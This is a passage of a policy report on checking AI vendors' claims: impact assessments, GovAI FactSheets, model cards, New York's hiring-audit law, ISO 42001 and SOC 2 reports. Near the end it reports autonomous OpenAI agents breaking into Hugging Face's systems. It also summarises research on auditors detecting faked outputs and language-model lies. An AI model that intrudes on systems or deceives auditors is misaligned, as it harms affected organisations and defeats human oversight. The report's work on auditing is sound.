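As soon as an assessment is published, an outsider can check whether its answers agree with each other and whether its points add up. The Government of Canada's portal lists each assessment's release date, so a reader who knows the launch date can also check whether the department published the assessment before it began using the system. Checking claims about existing safeguards, such as an override log, requires a reviewer or a records request.

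Predictions take longer to check, and nobody can check them unless officials have specified what they will measure. Suppose the housing office had forecast that no more than 5% of its summaries would leave out something important. Its test in June 2026 found omissions in 21 of 300 summaries, or 7%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain at least 21 such summaries roughly 8% of the time, so the result would not prove the forecast wrong. It would still give the office a reason to test more summaries, and others a reason to ask whether it had done so. The employment insurance assessment set no backlog target that anyone could check this way. Under the 2025 wording, departments are asked to state their current performance and how they expect the system to change it, which could produce better forecasts if officials answer with numbers.

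Canadian departments must review and update their assessments on a schedule they choose, and when a system's functionality or scope changes. It is unclear whether a vendor's switch to a new model version would count as a change in functionality if the product still performed the same task. A housing office could decide that it did not, and leave an assessment of the old model on its website.

A useful update would put the original forecast next to what happened, give the model version, the number of overrides and the results of any spot checks, and keep the earlier text available. The portal's entry for an immigration project on visitor records, for example, dates from October 2022 and was last modified in February 2025, but the listing includes no explanation of what changed. If the department had replaced a failed prediction with a more modest one, a reader who saw only the new version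 would think the forecast had been right.

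## Studies of procurement questionnaires and model cards

A housing office can update its impact assessment after a model change only if it knows about the change, and it usually has to learn this from its vendor. It also relies on the vendor for most information about the data flow and about any tests done before the sale. Buyers mostly get these facts by sending the vendor a questionnaire or by reading a model card that the developer has published.

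### What American cities ask vendors

According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet grew out of vendors' hesitation when the city asked them about privacy and data use. Staff in other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and in March 2024 they published the FactSheet and other templates. By August 2025 the coalition counted over 850 public agencies, and the same questions are harder for a vendor to ignore when they come from several hundred agencies rather than one city.

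The table compares the questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* with the housing office's eight facts. Vendors who want to join the coalition or sell to its members generally have to complete the FactSheet, but they decide how much to write in each box.

| Fact | What the vendor has to describe | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and decisions affected | Purpose, functions and intended domain | Which of this buyer's decisions the product would affect |
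| 2. Provider, model version, last change | Vendor, product name, general type of model, how often models change and whether the buyer can stay on the current one | The model's developer, its exact version and the date of the last change |
| 3. Data flow | Inputs, outputs, data protection frameworks and certificates | Who receives the buyer's data and how long they keep it |
| 4. Oversight points and override rate | Whether a person can overwrite an output, and whether the system learns from that | Any rate |
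| 5. Local test results | Test data, test conditions, current performance and any study of bias or accuracy | Results on this buyer's own cases |
| 6. Accountable official | Nothing | A named person |
| 7. Incident channel and reply time | How the agency can flag bias or poor performance | A reply time |
| 8. Date of the statement | Nothing | The date on which the vendor completed the form |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable, since a vendor cannot report results on a city's applications before the city has shared any. The missing date would be easy to add. Without it, a reader cannot tell from a completed FactSheet whether it describes the vendor's current product or one since replaced.

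### What vendors answered

Kuehnert and colleagues obtained 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some of them not public. They scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. An answer got 1 if it had little or no relevant information and 3 if it was substantive. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled their differences by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

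Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 reached the top score. They clearly described tools for processing building permits, for example, or for spotting urban blight. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one, and seven gave specific information. One vendor wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Another cited "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any language model.

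Answers about performance were worse. No vendor reached the top score, and 21 of the 39 reported no results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it. Other vendors gave a figure but called the test data internal or proprietary. None reported a test on a public dataset, which a buyer could have used to repeat the test or compare two products. Several answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A city might want to know how much time a tool saves, but that doesn't show whether its reports are accurate.

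Vendors disclosed plenty about purpose and little about results, which is close to what the theory of disclosure predicts. One exception was a vendor of an office chatbot that reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, a figure it would have withheld if it published only flattering ones. When asked for their responsible AI strategy, many vendors wrote nothing, gave a broken link or said that the work was still in progress.

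The sample probably favours vendors that disclose more. All of them had chosen to deal with a coalition that exists to ask questions, and companies that avoid it may disclose less. The scores also depend on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which boxes on the form corresponded to which part of a rubric written for other documents. They report high agreement between the two scorers but no statistic for it. Their main finding does not rest on fine distinctions, however, because it is easy to see whether an answer contains a performance figure.

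### One answer, rewritten

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This claim contains a number but is too vague to be proved false. If a buyer tried the product and found 80% of its answers correct, the vendor could reply that it had used easier questions, counted partly correct answers or tested an earlier version, and none of this would contradict the claim.

Here is a version that could be false, with invented details:

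> From 2 to 6 March 2026, two of our employees tested version 4.2 of the chatbot, running on the model version named in the attached schedule. They asked it 400 questions, drawn at random from those that residents of three client cities had asked in January. An answer counted as correct if both employees found that it agreed with the city's published rules and left out nothing the resident needed. They found 360 answers correct, or 90%. Buyers may see the questions, the answers and both sets of marks.

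A reported accuracy rate is less certain when the sample is small. If a system answers 360 of 400 questions correctly, its true rate for such questions probably lies between about 87% and 93%. A vendor whose system answered 18 of 20 questions correctly could also report 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

The rewritten claim still comes from the vendor, whose employees may have marked the answers generously. But a buyer can now check the marks on 30 of the answers, and can see that the questions came from other cities, whose residents may ask about different things. If the vendor moves to version 4.3, the buyer will know that the figure applies to an earlier version.

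### Why vendors say little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worry about who else will read their answers. In the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition warned vendors that it might make the information public. Answers kept off the public registry may still be open to a records request and could reach a competitor. "Everything's FOIAed", said one vendor, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Vendors were most protective of their methods, such as how they write prompts or adapt a model to a task. Smaller companies, which often have no legal department, felt especially exposed.

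A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know what the developer trained it on, so an honest answer would be that it does not know. Some vendors used the form to state what they were not responsible for. Others suggested replacing the free-text box with a list of common models since, as one put it, "everyone is using GPT".

Secrecy and dependence on another company's model justify withholding some facts but not others. A detailed prompt can be worth copying, and a vendor cannot disclose training data it has never seen. But a competitor gains little from learning that a test had 400 questions or took place in March. The vendor also knows which model it pays for, although it may prefer that customers not find out how much of the product another company built. Neither reason explains why 18 vendors named a metric but gave no result; they may never have run the test, or they may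 have disliked the result.

Legal risk is harder to weigh. A vendor that writes down an exact figure gives an unhappy customer something to sue over, and even an honest vendor could be sued if a later version performed worse. Giving the date and version would reduce the risk, because the vendor would then answer only for what was true at the time. Some risk is useful, though, because a buyer has more reason to believe a figure that would cost the vendor money if it were false.

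Buyers also help explain why vendors leave the performance box vague, since vendors lose nothing by doing so when buyers do not read it. Some officials pressed for details of training data, but a finance specialist from a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product would solve the problem. Many agencies lack the staff to interpret a technical answer, so they rely on certificates such as SOC 2, which mainly concern a company's security practices and do not show how well its AI works.

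### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works badly as an evaluation but better as the start of a longer exchange. A vendor who writes that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process" tells the buyer almost nothing, but the buyer can then ask who reviews what, and how long they have. A privacy specialist in a large city described a vendor that gave frank, imperfect answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, and advise cities to add pilots, tests or independent audits.

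This is sensible advice for a city with a privacy specialist. It would help less in the cities described earlier, where staff bought tools on a purchasing card, because no such conversation takes place. It also does little for people who aren't part of the conversation. If the vendor says by phone that its summaries sometimes drop attachments, the caseworkers' manager may find out, but the family whose doctor's letter was left out will not. Vendors who fear records requests also have a reason to save their most useful answers for a call.

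A salesperson's statements may not bind the vendor, because many commercial contracts contain a clause under which the signed text replaces everything the two sides said beforehand. The city official who heard the explanation may also leave, taking the knowledge with them. To keep what it has learned, the city has to put it in the contract as a warranty, which is a statement that the vendor guarantees is true and must answer for if it is not.

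### Clauses that turn answers into promises

The coalition's first templates included the FactSheet and a set of standard contractual clauses. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) singled out these two as critical to better purchasing, in an article co-written by someone who worked on AI for San José.

In Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. It also tells them to have vendors give notice before adding new AI features to a product. The memorandum does not bind cities, but the city employees who found AI appearing in software they already had would have had warning under a similar notice clause.

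Public buyers of AI can attach the European Union's model contractual clauses, updated in March 2025, to their ordinary contracts. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier agrees to hand over technical documentation and instructions for use, to cooperate with audits, and to help the buyer explain how the system arrived at a particular result. The clauses are voluntary, so a buyer has to ask for them and a supplier can refuse.

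For the housing office, four short terms would cover most of what it now takes on trust:

- The completed FactSheet is part of the contract, and the vendor warrants that it was accurate on the day of signature.
- The vendor names the developer and exact version of the model, and gives ten working days' written notice before either changes.
- The vendor deletes applications and letters within 30 days, keeps a log of the deletions and shows it to the city once a year.
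- The city may publish the model version, the retention period and the results of its own tests.

The third term changes the calculation in the earlier example, where a vendor secretly kept applicants' letters and had a 10% chance of being caught. If the contract guarantees that somebody asks and that the logs exist, that chance rises to 50%. The expected penalty is then €50,000, more than the €40,000 the vendor gained, so keeping the letters is no longer profitable. This assumes that the vendor keeps the log honestly and that the city reads it.

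The fourth term is for outsiders. Without it, a confidentiality clause could prevent the city from publishing facts it worked to establish. Even with this term, affected people could not enforce the contract, because they are not parties to it, but a journalist might obtain a copy through a records request and see what the vendor had promised.

Signing a warranty does not give a vendor information it lacks. If the company that rents out the model changes it without notice, the vendor cannot give ten days' warning. It could promise to pass on any notice within a day of receiving it, and to state which facts it has only from its supplier. Small cities may lack the bargaining power to get even those promises, which is a reason for a coalition to use the same clauses.

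### What model cards contain

The developer of the underlying model may have published facts that the vendor does not pass on. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented in January 2019, proposed that every card begin with the model's developer, version and date, and an address for questions. Further sections cover intended uses, test data and training data. Such a card would contain several facts that the FactSheet omits.

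In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. GovAI's vendors, by contrast, gave poor information about training data, perhaps because many had not trained the model they were selling. Both groups reported little about how well their models worked.

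Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. If the cards caused the increase, users notice documentation and developers have some reason to supply it, but the increase would not show that anyone had checked what the cards said.

That study is now mainly of historical interest, because it looked at shared models of every size, while most vendors of language-model products rent their models from a few large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on those companies. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what each had disclosed about its main model and its own practices. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic,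 Google, Meta and OpenAI fell in the middle.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop exaggerates how much less open companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed many indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Some companies did become less open, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

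Developers usually published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model can score well on questions that were in its training data, so a buyer cannot tell how well a high-scoring model would perform on new ones. Developers' disclosures about data flow differed in ways that matter to a deployer. For example, OpenAI disclosed enough to satisfy the indicator on data retention and deletion, but Anthropic did not.

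The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Companies may disclose more when customers can ask questions and go elsewhere, though three companies are a small sample. The scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better than those whose information the researchers gathered. Like the content analyses of public registers, the index measures how much is disclosed, not whether it is accurate.

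### Why a card cannot describe a deployment

The model behind the housing product could have an excellent card, with an exact version number and careful test results showing that it summarises news articles and reports accurately. But the housing office gives the model handwritten forms and scanned doctors' letters, which the developer has never seen. The software company's 200-word limit may also be causing the summaries to leave out the letters. Even if everything on the card were true, the office's own test would still find something important missing from 7% of summaries.

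The same model could do well in a neighbouring city where applications are short, or where caseworkers always open the attachments. The card can therefore support the second fact and give the office reason to test for the weaknesses the developer has reported. It cannot replace the fifth fact, the results on local cases, and it contains nothing about overrides or complaints. It also does not prove that the vendor is running the model the card describes, which takes a different kind of test.

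### The American rule for health software

For nearly two years, the United States has required something like a model card at the point where a deployer uses the product. Hospitals and clinics keep patients' records in software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency. Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that this software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals. Many of these products include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis.

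Since January 2025, developers who supply such a tool with certified software have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists these attributes, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. A hospital could therefore check whether a sepsis alert was designed for patients like its own before switching it on.

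In October 2026, ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that ends the requirement. The rule removes the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers will no longer have to review and update the attributes regularly. The old requirement remains in force until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, the date given in GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

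According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance was discouraging investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and anti-discrimination rules. The expected savings of $1.55 billion come from the whole rule, which also removes 14 unrelated or loosely related certification criteria, so they can't be used to estimate what the cards cost.

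The first reason recalls Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that people do not read mandated disclosures. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a developer validated an alert, and a card meant only for doctors would be hard to defend. But most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor such tools. These staff may need a card only a few times, when they buy a tool or when it starts to go wrong, so counting how often clinicians open it on the ward would miss that use.

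ONC's third reason leaves a gap, because many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic argues that hospitals will have to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements for those tools and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital that rents the same software may get only what the developer chooses to supply. The small hospital would benefit from saving a copy of the current answers before 28 December.

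## Checks on mandated audits and audit standards

Vendors write FactSheets and model cards about their own products, and few buyers can check them. In an audit, someone else does the checking. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring audits of some hiring tools. Because employers must publish the results, two groups of researchers and a state auditor have been able to check how well the audits work.

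### What New York City's hiring law requires

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a compilation of the law, the city's rules and official guidance, defines these tools as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

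The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law applies to a company that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not to one that uses the same software and weighs all three equally. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights.

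An employer that is covered must publish these facts on its website before using the tool:

- the date of the latest audit, and where the auditor's data came from
- the number of applicants in each sex and race or ethnicity category, and in each combination of the two
- the rate at which the tool selected people in each category, or scored them above the median
- a comparison of those rates, called the impact ratio
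- the number of people whose category is unknown
- the date on which the employer began using the tool.

The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The law does not require a version number, so a reader may not know whether the audited tool is the one now in use.

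The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with very uneven results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### How the impact ratio works

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, so the tool in this example just passes. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

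Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors in New York must leave these people out of the calculation and report only how many there were. If one of them was a woman the tool rejected, the women's true rate in the example would be 40 out of 101, and the ratio would fall to 0.79. The table shows what could happen with 20 such applicants.

| The 20 applicants of unrecorded sex | Women who advanced | Men who advanced | Impact ratio |
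|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
| 10 women, of whom 2 advanced, and 10 men, of whom 6 advanced | 42 of 110 | 56 of 110 | 0.75 |
| 20 women, none of whom advanced | 40 of 120 | 50 of 100 | 0.67 |
| 20 women, all of whom advanced | 60 of 120 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |

The last two rows use Gerchick and colleagues' method for setting limits on a published ratio. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Dividing each limit by the published rate of the most selected group gives the range for the ratio. The researchers acknowledge that the unrecorded applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group.

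Missing data matters much more for small groups. The city's rules include an example audit with 1,390 men, 1,181 women and 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The impact ratio for women is 0.98, and it would still be 0.81 if all 250 were women whom the tool had rejected. But the audit has only 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants. If all 250 belonged to that group, its ratio could be anything from 0.12 to 1.78, depending on how many of them the tool had selected. An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

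For tools that give scores, auditors calculate how many people in each group scored above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 of them men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

### Searching employers' websites

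For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers found no report for about 95% of those employers, but they did not conclude that all of these were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover the way it uses one. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It might also have paid for an audit and kept the result private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders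 can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of them may well have been right.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

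The results employers published were mostly favourable, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the students began searching, although Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

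Disclosure theory predicts this pattern, in which good results are more likely to reach the public. Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. The researchers calculate that an employer that breaks the law every day for a year risks at most $547,500, and only if the city acts. Publishing a poor ratio could give a rejected applicant evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. The law may still have changed some behaviour, since one employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

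### Reading the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but such software does not always score or rank people, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how many companies are evading the law.

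Missing demographic data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. When an audit gave their number, the researchers calculated limits for each ratio. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

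Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. In one audit, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can't detect bias in a tool, because the tool did not produce the scores. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

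Real data could mislead readers too. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to share the same analyses. The rules can allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue would learn little about how JetBlue itself uses the tool.

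The reports also made it hard to follow a tool over time. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. Some employers and auditors put the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results for anyone who had not saved a copy. When ratios changed between 2023 and 2024, the researchers often could not tell whether the tool had changed, because the audits gave no version number.

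More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found only nine low ratios out of 386, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit can include a dozen or more ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The later study also covered more reports.

A reader can catch some errors with a calculator. In several tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants beside it. The city's own model audit contains a similar error. One table lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom 204 advanced, and gives an impact ratio of 0.97. A more detailed table lists 205 men and 190 women in that group, of whom 172 advanced, which would make the ratio 0.84. The second table has 32 fewer selections but only 13 fewer applicants, so the missing applicants can't account for the whole difference. The figures are only an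 illustration, so the error harmed no one, but the same kind of error in a real audit could hide a disparity.

Auditors' verdicts deserve particular caution. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Checking the city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published report 2024-N-6, an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

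The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The city had an office with technical expertise and a formal procedure for such reviews, but the department had used neither.

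These were possible violations, and nobody has ruled on them. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about one in 17, and to deter anyone, a fine would have to be roughly 17 times what an employer gains by breaking the law. The true detection rate may be even lower, because the review did not cover employers that had published nothing. Its 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had already published something.

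The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general information line, and trying to report problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, and that the system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

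The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers cannot get through. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to fix the complaint process, consult technical experts and track whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody has reported, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

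Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement. However, their figures on the 32 companies match DLA Piper's, and their account includes findings unfavourable to auditors.

The department has since become more ambitious. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October article in the labour newspaper The Chief, reports that Levine's AI strategy also emphasises existing laws. Pricing and subscriptions have been prominent early targets, and investigators will have to divide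 their time between these and hiring audits.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

New York's law tells auditors to measure a tool's results. The certificates on which many public agencies rely mostly concern something else.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, decide what to do about them, keep records, audit itself and correct the failures it finds. It then hires a certification body, which reviews the documents and looks for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

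The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for any product. The software company could earn a certificate with the 7% error rate the housing office found, provided it had a sound process for finding such errors and deciding how to respond. A company with that process is more likely to notice when a new model version makes the summaries worse, but a buyer cannot learn the error rate from the certificate.

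A certificate's coverage depends on how its scope is worded. A certificate for "the development of document-processing software" might exclude the team that runs the software for customers, a recently acquired product, or the company that supplies the language model. It would not cover the housing office's caseworkers, because a vendor's certificate concerns the vendor's own organisation.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

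A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls an organisation uses to protect systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the organisation can add availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). For a Type 1 report, the firm examines whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

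| Document | What is usually public | What the scope can leave out | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation, scope, dates and certification body; rarely the audit report or the list of controls applied | Some products, teams and sites; suppliers; customers' use of the product; measured accuracy | That the certificate is current and the certification body is accredited, by asking the bodies concerned |
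| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Often only a badge or a sentence on a website; customers may see the report under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the controls worked on any other day; optional topics; suppliers | With the report: the date, the system described and the auditor's opinion |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, though some organisations also publish a short version called a SOC 3 report | Anything before or after the period; optional topics; suppliers | With the report: the period, the tests, and any failures the auditor found |

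A Type 2 report could support one of the housing office's facts. If the software company promises to delete applicants' letters within 30 days and includes that promise in its description of the system, the accounting firm can test whether the company keeps it. The housing office, which now takes that claim on trust, would then have evidence from the accounting firm.

The buyer would still need to read past the opinion on the first pages. Reports often exclude a company's suppliers, a practice accountants call the carve-out method. If the report excludes the company that runs the language model, it contains no test of whether that company deleted its copy of the letters. Many reports also list controls that the customer must operate itself, such as removing the accounts of staff who have left. If the city does not operate these controls, the vendor's controls may not protect the applicants'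 data.

Auditors usually test a sample. If the vendor failed to delete 5% of letters on time and the auditor checked 25, the auditor would have a 28% chance of finding no failures. A clean result is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence against occasional lapses. Audit reports are also limited by their dates, so one covering January to June 2026 contains no evidence about the model version that the housing office's vendor adopted on 14 October.

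An affected person can use very little of this. The homeless family is not a customer of the software company and has no right to see its SOC 2 report. If its agreement with the vendor allows, the housing office could help by publishing the type of report, the period it covers, the topics the auditor examined and the names of any suppliers left out. The statement "Our vendor is SOC 2 certified" omits almost all of these details and is inaccurate, because an accounting firm issues an opinion, not a certificate.

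### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors often ask for deeper access to a model, and companies often refuse in order to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much that access helps compared with data (the number of questions an auditor can put to the model) and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied all three resources across three tasks.

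In the first task, the simulated auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, much as a New York auditor compares selection rates. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. More data cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power to use it, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

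The example with 200 job applicants shows why sample size matters. Even if a tool treated men and women exactly alike, chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in six. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. An auditor of a hiring tool would usually learn more from complete applicant records than from the model's inner workings.

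The results were different in the second task, where the simulated company sometimes cheated by answering the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor that could see only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. Seeing inside the model raised the average detection score to about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. It is harder to fake all the intermediate calculations that should have led to an answer than to fake the answer alone.

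In the third task, the auditor had to recognise lies told by four large language models. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer. With both the 3,000 transcripts and the internal view, it scored 0.98. But auditors trained on one type of lie did much worse on others, averaging 0.67 even with full access and the most data. A method that works in a demonstration may therefore fail on the kind of deception a real company or model produces.

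The first two tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures would not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. The general result is still useful: the access an auditor needs depends on the claim and on how far the auditor can trust the company to supply honest evidence. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to documents and logs, which an auditor would need to check an override rate or a deletion promise.

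Companies can also limit what outside investigators examine and report. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked for and did not get. Local Law 144 does not require this.

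### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An organisation's own staff usually have the best access for an audit, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, and that the results rarely leave the organisation. External auditors are supposed to solve that problem, but the organisation being audited, or its vendor, usually chooses and pays them.

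New York City's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit, and the vendor may commission the audit and coordinate the data. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, so an employer dissatisfied with its auditor can hire a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to prefer test data, make assumptions that favour the client, and report that the tool passed.

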